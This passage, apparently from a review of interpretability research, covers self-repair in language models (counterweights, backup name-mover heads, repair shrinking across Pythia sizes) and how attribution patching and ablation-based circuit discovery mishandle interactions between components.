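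An ablation that brings the dose to 0 raises the contribution by 1 in every row. Only the dose of +½ shows that the counterweights have already begun to respond while the backup has not yet reached its threshold. The counterweight in the last row also contributes nothing in the intact model, so it would look dormant, but its contribution is zero only because its constant and its response to the core cancel out.

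Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. To test whether the relationship was linear, they fitted straight lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 before running doses of +½ and −½. The lines predicted the results at the two new doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

The weights also partly indicate which components will respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes in with the directions each component reads from. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), though the match doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. The match also correlates about equally well with a component's effect in the intact model, so it isn't specific to the slope. The pretrained versions of the four models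 had many of the same counterweights, so chat training didn't create those.

### The name movers on the same scale

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. The published circuit has ten heads in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven of the ten responded linearly, all in the opposite direction to the change. Head 10.7, which suppresses copied words, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was backup name mover 11.2, at −0.13.

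Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, negative name mover 11.10, first contributed less and then more as the dose fell. When Ahmad and colleagues also held head 10.7 at its value from the partner prompt, 11.10's response became almost linear and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. Head 10.7 had been offsetting most of the change before it reached 11.10. A component's slope therefore depends on whether the components between it and the core can also change.

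Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. The word "counterweight" can mislead, because a head can have a negative slope without working against the right name. Five of the seven heads are backup name movers, and a head that copies the right name more strongly as the name movers weaken also has a negative slope. The experiment supports a gradual response over a sudden one, but it doesn't show that backup heads merely stop subtracting.

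### How much the straight line shows

The test for the 68 directions checks only whether the slope differs from zero, not whether the relation is linear. Interpolating between neighbouring doses predicted the two new doses with about a quarter of the squared error of a straight line, and a quadratic curve did better still. The true relation is therefore slightly curved, although the curvature hardly changes the estimated slopes. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows a smooth response, not specifically a linear one. They also don't rule out components that don't respond to the core in the intact model and activate only under ablation.

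The line fits only within the natural range, between the neuron's activations on the two statements. Beyond full inversion, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions kept following their lines. This limits how far the formula applies to ordinary ablations, many of which land outside that range. In GPT-2 small, replacing head 9.6's output with its average moved its output outside the range for 40% of the prompt pairs.

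Ahmad and colleagues picked the components by searching the weights for directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes that selection and not the models as a whole. Apart from the ten heads in GPT-2 small, all the evidence comes from one true-or-false task with a one-word answer.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) gives some indirect support for the view that recovery doesn't need a special mechanism to switch on. Garg and Beck damaged the input instead of the model, deleting, replacing or misspelling words in prompts for five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They then moved the model's internal state step by step from its value on the clean prompt to its value on the damaged one. The logits changed almost in proportion to the size of the step when the model still answered correctly,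 but departed from a straight line several times more when it failed. These results describe the rest of the network as a whole, not any particular component.

### An exact account of the loss

Slopes describe how single components respond, but not how much of the damage reaches the output. For that, Gupta and colleagues use the accounting they applied to GPT-2 XL, which one can rearrange as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

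*D* is the lost contribution and *H* the remaining harm. To calculate the terms, let $\Delta a_i$ be the change in component *i*'s direct contribution, measured with the normalisation factor of the intact run. Then

$$D=-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{damaged}}\Delta a_i,\qquad R=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{copy suppression}}\Delta a_i,\qquad B=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{all others}}\Delta a_i$$

and *N* is whatever remains, which comes from the change in the final normalisation.

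Because *N* is defined as the remainder, the identity holds for any intervention. It is useful for showing where the repair came from. Any of the three repair terms can be negative, in which case it adds to the harm. *B* is a net figure, so it may be small because large changes in opposite directions cancel out.

"Standing suppression" is Gupta and colleagues' term for the amount that copy-suppression heads subtract in the intact model. The heads can restore more than this amount only by starting to support the right name.

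### Six sizes of Pythia

"When Bigger Becomes Brittle" applies this to six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Gupta and colleagues disabled the main name-copying heads one after another until the lost contribution reached 0.5 logits. If the rest of the network had not responded, the logit difference would have fallen by 0.5. In Pythia-410M, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the logit difference ended slightly higher than before. In Pythia-12B, the logit difference still fell by about 0.38.

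Standing suppression fell over the same range. The copy-suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M (25% of the normal logit difference) but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B (5%). The larger model therefore had much less suppression to release.

Gupta and colleagues also ran all six models on 2,000 new prompts with somewhat heavier damage. The table combines the responses of heads and MLPs in *B*.

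| Pythia model | Lost (*D*) | Less suppression (*R*) | Other components (*B*) | Normalisation (*N*) | Harm (*H*) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
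| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

Repair drops sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The three smaller models made up for the whole loss, and the three larger ones for less than half. Weaker suppression can't explain the drop, because the release of suppression was greater in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.4-billion one. Instead, the response of the other components, nearly all of it from attention heads, collapsed. Each size has only one trained model, so some of the unevenness may be chance.

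### Backup heads that still matter in large models

Large models can have working backup heads even when the net response to damage is small. Gupta and colleagues held the heads that responded most helpfully to the damage at their normal outputs, so they couldn't adjust. This increased the harm in all six models. It added 0.30 logits of harm in Pythia-12B, even though the net response of all the remaining heads except the copy-suppression heads had been only 0.07. It added only 0.15 in Pythia-410M, where repair was complete.

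The response is also spread across more heads in the larger model. On the prompts that Gupta and colleagues used for selection, one head supplied at least 90% of the helpful response in Pythia-1B, while Pythia-12B needed 34 heads to reach the same share. They suggest that other heads may respond in the opposite direction and cancel much of the benefit, but they haven't tested this.

The two kinds of repair can also substitute for each other. Holding the main backup head of Pythia-1B at its normal output added only 0.10 logits of harm. When Gupta and colleagues held the copy-suppression heads as well, the harm rose from −0.23 to 0.82, about the size of the original loss. The copy-suppression heads have a value of −0.05 in the table, probably because the backup head had already restored the signal they suppress, which left them little to release. That value therefore doesn't mean that they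 can't repair anything.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that standing suppression may fall in larger models because smaller ones overshoot their final preference for the right name and rely on suppression to bring it back down. The logit lens shows the preference rising above its final value in the middle layers of the four smaller models and then falling, while in the two largest it is highest at the output. At checkpoints from the training of four models, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that one causes the other. The overshoot also disappears when one compares the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name.

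### OPT and lower precision

The OPT model family shows a similar trend. Gupta and colleagues compared four sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, at a loss of 0.5 logits. Copy-suppression heads offset less of the loss in each larger model, and in the largest they subtracted slightly more than before the loss. The comparison covers only this kind of repair, not how much harm reaches the output.

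They measured that harm in both families after storing each weight in the name-copying heads with four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest OPT model to 98% in the largest, and from 55% to 91% in Pythia, with some variation at the sizes in between. Pruning gave less consistent results. Larger models repaired less when Gupta and colleagues removed half of the heads, deliberately including many of the main name-copying ones, but there was no clear trend when they chose the heads at random.

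All these experiments use templated prompts for the indirect object task. They show that one retrieval circuit is easier to damage in the larger models of two families, but they don't show that larger models repair themselves less in general.

### Different estimates for normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues put normalisation's share of the repair at no more than 4.5%, a figure that comes from doses far beyond full inversion. Within the natural range, the highest share was 0.6%. As the dose fell, the counterweights they checked switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. Normalisation's rescaling can't cause that switch, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number never changes its sign.

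The *N* column in the Pythia table is easier to compare with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%, since both measure repair as a share of the contribution that an ablation removed. In Pythia, normalisation restored between 1% and 15% of that contribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that about 80% of the backup heads' growth in importance remained with the normalisation factor frozen. Normalisation therefore contributes to repair after a deletion, but it doesn't explain why counterweights and backup heads respond.

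### Signs of compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

There is little evidence from commercial models. Kamath and colleagues had to steer 3 to 10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many to get the same effect.

In the unfrozen model, then, changes in the other heads' attention must on balance have worked against the intervention. This fits Kamath and colleagues' hypothesis that later heads compensate, which they leave for later work. The result comes from one behaviour and is a count of heads rather than a measure of how much of the lost signal the others restored, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages for Pythia.

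### Measurements that could reconcile the findings

The dose experiments and the scaling results agree better than they first appear to, because counterweights can be common in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and still repair little. Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights throughout models of this size, but these restored only 6 to 11% of the lost margin in the three chat models with reported figures. In the pretrained versions, the share was 11 to 27%. The true shares could be higher, because the selection may have missed other components that help.

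The Hydra effect is harder to reconcile with these results. In a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss from an ablation in the middle layers, more than twice the share in Pythia-6.9B. The two models are nearly the same size, so size can't be the only factor. The Chinchilla experiment also removed whole layers and tested factual recall, either of which could affect the result. Applying Gupta and colleagues' accounting to factual prompts in all six Pythia models, removing single heads in some runs and whole layers in others, would separate the effect of size from those of the task and the kind of damage.

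Pythia-1B would be a good place to test whether damage triggers repair, because a single head does most of the repair there. An experimenter could reduce the output of the name-copying heads in small steps. If the backup head's contribution rises from the first step, it was already coupled to them, whereas a contribution that stays flat before rising would indicate a threshold. The same experiment in Pythia-12B would show whether its 34 backup heads respond more weakly or whether counteracting heads cancel their effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one could record the attention of the unsteered heads while gradually increasing the steering.

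## Adding up the effects of single components

When researchers ablate one component at a time in an otherwise intact model, a backup head gets a low score because it does little until another head fails. Most automatic circuit discovery methods start with separate scores like these and treat the highest-scoring components as the circuit. This is reliable only if the effect of ablating a set of components is roughly the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone.

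### How the search scores components

Ablating or patching each component takes a separate run of the model, which is practical for the heads of GPT-2 small but not for the neurons of a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If $\mathcal L$ measures the behaviour, and a component has activation $n(x)$ on the normal prompt and $n(x')$ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of patching it is

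$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n=n(x)}$$

Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component.

A gradient describes very small changes, but a patch can make a large change. Kramár and colleagues found two situations where this makes attribution patching miss important components. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head puts 99.8% of its attention on one token because that token's score is 6 above the combined score of the others, and the patch lowers the score by 12. The attention then falls to 0.2%, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 3 percentage points. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax for each patched query or key and uses gradients only for the computation after the softmax.

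In the second situation, a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later components, as can happen with self-repair. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

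In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other approximations that Kramár and colleagues tried, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. They recommend patching the top-ranked components to check the estimates. This identifies components that were wrongly ranked as important but not those that were missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be. This check assumes that a group's effect is approximately the sum of its members' effects. AtP\* estimates single effects more accurately, but it doesn't test whether they add up.

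Other methods score connections instead of components. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, treating a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Edge attribution patching ranks them all with gradients, and another approach learns a mask that switches connections off. The ACDC algorithm tests each connection while leaving out those it has already removed, so it detects some interactions that a plain ranking misses.

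### AND gates and OR gates

Suppose heads A and B together raise a logit difference by 4. The increase may require both heads (an AND gate), either head alone may be enough (an OR gate), or each head may add 2.

| How A and B combine | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction | Gain from restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
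| Addition | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

As in Heimersheim and Nanda's comparison of noising and denoising, ablating one head reveals the AND gate and hides the OR gate, while restoring one head does the reverse. Adding up the single losses predicts a joint loss of 8 for the AND gate and 0 for the OR gate, although it is 4 in both cases. The interaction is the size of this error. With $E(M)$ for the loss from ablating a set *M*,

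$$I_{AB}=E(AB)-E(A)-E(B)$$

If the interaction is negative, each head matters less once the other is gone, and if it is positive, each matters more.

Papers label these signs differently. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports that ablating selected heads and MLP neurons together in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, had about 24% less effect than the sum of the two separate ablations. The paper calls this redundancy, but an AND gate produces a joint effect below the sum, while backup heads produce one above it. The result is also a single measurement, and the interactions in the other models were too small to interpret.

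*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies which gates each search method finds. Methods that corrupt components in a normal run find all the inputs of an AND gate. Gradient-based rankings of this kind miss OR gates entirely, because a small change to one input has no effect while the other is working. Step-by-step pruning finds only one input of a two-input OR gate, because it can remove A without any loss but must then keep B.

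Chen and colleagues therefore search twice, once by corrupting components in a normal run and once by restoring them in a corrupted run. They assign connections found only in the first search to AND gates and those found only in the second to OR gates. They classify connections found in both as additive. The two searches need comparable cut-offs, or additive connections can be mislabelled.

### Scoring the IOI heads in both directions

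Real heads also get very different scores in the two directions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names.

| Heads | Rank when corrupted in a normal run | Rank when restored in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | 12 | 1 |
| Four backup heads that copy the right name | 15–128 | 4–12 |
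| Nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 2–26 | 19–139 |

Restoring head 9.9 on its own raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in a normal run lowered the difference by only 0.29. The nine heads in the last row show the opposite pattern, because their output is useful only when later heads also work normally. Ranking these heads by either test alone would not put all of them near the top.

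The difference between a component's two scores measures its interaction with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this interaction is at most

$$\lVert\delta_M\rVert\;\lVert\delta_B\rVert\;\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the last factor measures how far the rest of the model, $\Psi$, is from linear. Interactions should therefore be small when the two prompts are similar. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the rank correlation between the scores was 0.92, compared with 0.51 for unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15.

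Some benchmarks for circuit discovery can't expose this problem. They use small transformers compiled from known programs, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of the 129 compiled models they checked.

### More than two components

For larger sets, the Möbius formula defines the interaction of a set *T* as the part of its joint effect that its smaller subsets don't already explain:

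$$I_T=\sum_{A\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,E(A),\qquad E(M)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq M}I_T$$

For three heads it gives

$$I_{ABC}=E(ABC)-E(AB)-E(AC)-E(BC)+E(A)+E(B)+E(C)$$

Suppose any one of three heads is enough to add 4 logits. Ablating one or two of them has no effect, but ablating all three removes the 4 logits. The three-way interaction is therefore 4, and tests of individual heads and pairs would not detect it.

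Testing every set of components quickly becomes impossible as the sets get larger. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating each of the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B separately on 48 prompts takes three minutes on one GPU. At that speed, testing all pairs would take about a day and all triples about a year. The 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small have $2^{32{,}000}$ subsets, a number with more than 9,600 digits.

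In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) picked ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small and tested all 1,024 subsets. They scored each head by how much restoring it raised the logit difference. With the other nine ablated, restoring name mover 9.9 or previous token head 4.11 had almost no effect (−0.05 and −0.02). With the most favourable selection of the other heads in place, the gains were 0.53 and 0.44. They count name mover 10.0 as a third example of this pattern, but restoring it alone lowered the logit difference by 0.24, so it was harmful rather than weak.

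They also scored the interactions between pairs of heads. Because they restored heads instead of ablating them, a positive score means that the two heads depend on each other. The scores were highest between the induction head and the four S-inhibition heads, averaging 0.38. The induction head and the previous token head that feeds it scored 0.28. The duplicate token head and the induction head were redundant, as expected of two routes for the same information. But each pair's score is the largest value over the 256 possible settings of the other eight heads, so it may differ from the pair's interaction in the intact model.

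A compromise that takes less compute is to build up a set one head at a time. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes a search that suppresses a growing group of heads, at each step adding the head whose suppression causes the most further damage. This can find a head whose effect appears only after others are suppressed. However, the search considers only the 30 heads with the largest single effects, so it may leave out a backup head that is inactive in the intact model.

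### Removing the known heads first

"Conditional Co-Ablation" introduces a method that starts from a set of heads already known to be important and looks for other heads that matter more once those are removed. The main test is again the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where the correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's.

| Heads set to zero | Sum of the separate losses | Joint loss |
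|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the losses roughly add up. Ablating both groups causes a loss 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses. The interaction between the groups accounts for 0.72 of the 1.30 total (1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30).

To find such heads without knowing them in advance, the method ablates each candidate *u* twice, once in the intact model and once with the known set *S* already removed. With $z_M$ for the logits after ablating *M*, the score is

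$$\text{score}(u)=\text{size}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\text{size}\big(z_\emptyset-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

where "size" is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Before taking sizes, the difference between the two effects is exactly the sum of all the interactions between *u* and any part of *S*. With three name movers there are seven such interactions per candidate, and the method obtains their sum without measuring them individually. Scoring the 141 other heads takes 283 runs in addition to the normal one.

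The resulting ranking recovers the eight known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. The best attribution score from the intact model, a version of AtP\*, reached 0.665. Despite the ranking's high AUC, only four of its first eight heads are known backups.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results may explain part of this. Three of the four backup heads that copy the right name had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so one wouldn't expect their scores to grow. The effect of another backup head, 10.2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

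The ranking depends on which heads the experimenter removes first. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them disturbed the model. When they removed these sets first instead of the name movers, the average AUC was about 0.40.

### Why a score from the intact model can fail

"Conditional Co-Ablation" also proves that no score based only on a component's own behaviour in the intact model can always identify backups. The proof uses a model whose logits are

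$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\big[q+(1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where *q* is 1 while the main component works and 0 after its removal, $a_b$ is the activation of a backup, and *w* is a fixed change to the logits. A second component has the same activation as the backup but doesn't affect the logits at all.

When *q* is 1, the term with $a_b$ is zero. Both components then have the same activation, a gradient of zero and no effect when ablated, so any score calculated from these quantities must be the same for both. When *q* is 0, ablating the backup removes *w* from the logits, while ablating the other component still changes nothing.

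The proof assumes a perfectly dormant backup, but real backups already contribute something in the intact model. It also covers only scores computed for each component separately. Relationships between heads can reveal backups in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output follows that of the name movers from prompt to prompt reaches an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything. But removing the heads chosen this way reproduced the effect of removing the real backups less closely than removing those chosen by conditional co-ablation.

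Existing scores also improve greatly when one compares their values before and after removing the name movers. Subtracting the AtP\* score in the intact model from the score after the removal gives an AUC of 0.938, almost the same as the full method. Most of the gain therefore comes from this comparison rather than from the particular way of measuring the effect.

### Completing a circuit

A circuit is complete in this sense if removing parts of it has the same effect as removing them from the whole model. The researchers removed the name movers from the full model and from a circuit without backups, and found that the resulting changes in the correct name's lead differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50.

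The eight known backups reduced the gap only to 0.30. Choosing the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal, without subtracting their effects in the intact model, reduced it to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. A small gap therefore shows that a circuit reacts to this damage by the right amount, but it may do so with the wrong heads.

The researchers also tested induction in eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B. They removed the four strongest induction heads from each model, together with ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as choosing the ten extra heads at random. Choosing them by their ordinary AtP\* scores in the intact model worked about as well, with an average ratio of 6.9 compared with 6.7 for conditional co-ablation. Removing a head can do damage because the head was already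 important in the intact model, so these results don't show that conditional co-ablation finds backups in larger models.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

Researchers usually judge a finished circuit by its faithfulness score, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's output when everything else is ablated. (Despite the name, it doesn't check whether the circuit takes the same steps.) Khadka calculates it as

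$$f=1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}}$$

where KL measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the same distance with every connection cut. A perfect match scores 1. Both distances depend on what replaces the missing activations, so changing the corrupted prompt can change the score of the same circuit.

Suppose a circuit adds 2 to a logit difference and the rest of the model adds 1. Replacing the rest's activations with their averages changes its contribution to 0.8, and taking them from a corrupted prompt changes it to −1. Even with no interactions, the circuit reproduces 67% of the logit difference under zero ablation, 93% with averages and 33% with the corrupted prompt. The 93% includes the 0.8 that comes from outside the circuit.

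Interactions between components make the scores even harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit, which lowered the logit difference by 1.44. When they had already corrupted the circuit, corrupting the other heads raised the difference by 1.08. As a result, corrupting all 144 heads lowered it less (3.68) than corrupting only the 26 in the circuit (4.75). The outside heads push the output towards the correct name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong name when it is corrupted, so a single faithfulness score can't describe their role.

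The choice of ablation also affects which heads look important. In "Conditional Co-Ablation", ranking heads by single ablations identified the backup heads with an AUC of 0.60 when setting outputs to zero and 0.75 when replacing them with averages. The conditional score's AUC varied less, from 0.94 to 0.97 across four kinds of ablation. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, induction head 5.5 ranked second when the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, but was outside the top 26 when the prompt only swapped the two names.

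Checking each part of an explanation separately doesn't avoid the problem, because small errors can build up. If each of 20 steps is right for 99% of inputs, the whole chain may be right for only 80%. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires testing the steps together as well as individually. The paper applies these tests to small models trained on logic puzzles and modular addition.

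### Several circuits for one behaviour

Because of OR gates, different circuits can have the same faithfulness score. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every input of each AND gate and additive connection, but only one input of each OR gate, which can be any of them. A model with ten independent two-input OR gates would have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ such circuits, and the one a pruning algorithm returns could depend on the order in which it tests connections.

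Most of these ties can be ruled out by also requiring that the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed from the full model. The circuit must then contain all the inputs of every OR gate. But on its own, this second requirement can be met with only one input of each AND gate, which creates new ties. A circuit that meets both requirements must contain all the inputs of every gate, so it is larger than it would need to be to meet either one alone.

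It is less clear how many distinct circuits real models have for a behaviour. Khadka trained a program to prune GPT-2 small and found two circuits for predicting pronouns from names, one with 628 connections and a score of 0.997, the other with 390 connections and a score of 0.995. Their scores are nearly equal, but the smaller circuit could be mostly contained in the larger one. Two equally faithful circuits with little overlap would be stronger evidence that the behaviour has more than one explanation.

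### When single scores work

Most heads don't interact as strongly as the name movers and their backups. "Conditional Co-Ablation" reports that the losses from ablating a random set of the same size in GPT-2 small are approximately additive, though it gives no exact figure. Strong interactions may therefore be concentrated among heads that work on the same task, which are the heads that circuit discovery tries to find. Additivity in random sets is therefore only limited evidence that effects add up within a circuit.

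Gradient-based rankings can still narrow the search considerably. Before pruning, Khadka used one to keep 3,000 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. For 19 tasks and task variants, these connections alone had faithfulness scores between 0.85 and 1.00, so removing the other nine tenths or so lost little of the behaviour. A high score doesn't rule out that the ranking missed backups, however.

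The other argument for single scores is that they take less compute, especially in large models. Attribution patching needs three passes per pair of prompts, however many components the model has. Nobody could test all pairs of the 2.7 billion neuron activations that Kramár and colleagues counted, so a first-order estimate is often the only practical one.

Scoring components in both directions is a useful check because a large difference between the two scores reveals an interaction, but a small difference is less conclusive. Head 10.2's two scores differed by only 0.07, yet its effect grew sixfold once the name movers were removed. The comparison covers the head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, so it can miss interactions with particular heads. Repeating the AtP\* ranking after removing the strongest heads could catch cases like this, using roughly twice the compute of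 a single ranking.
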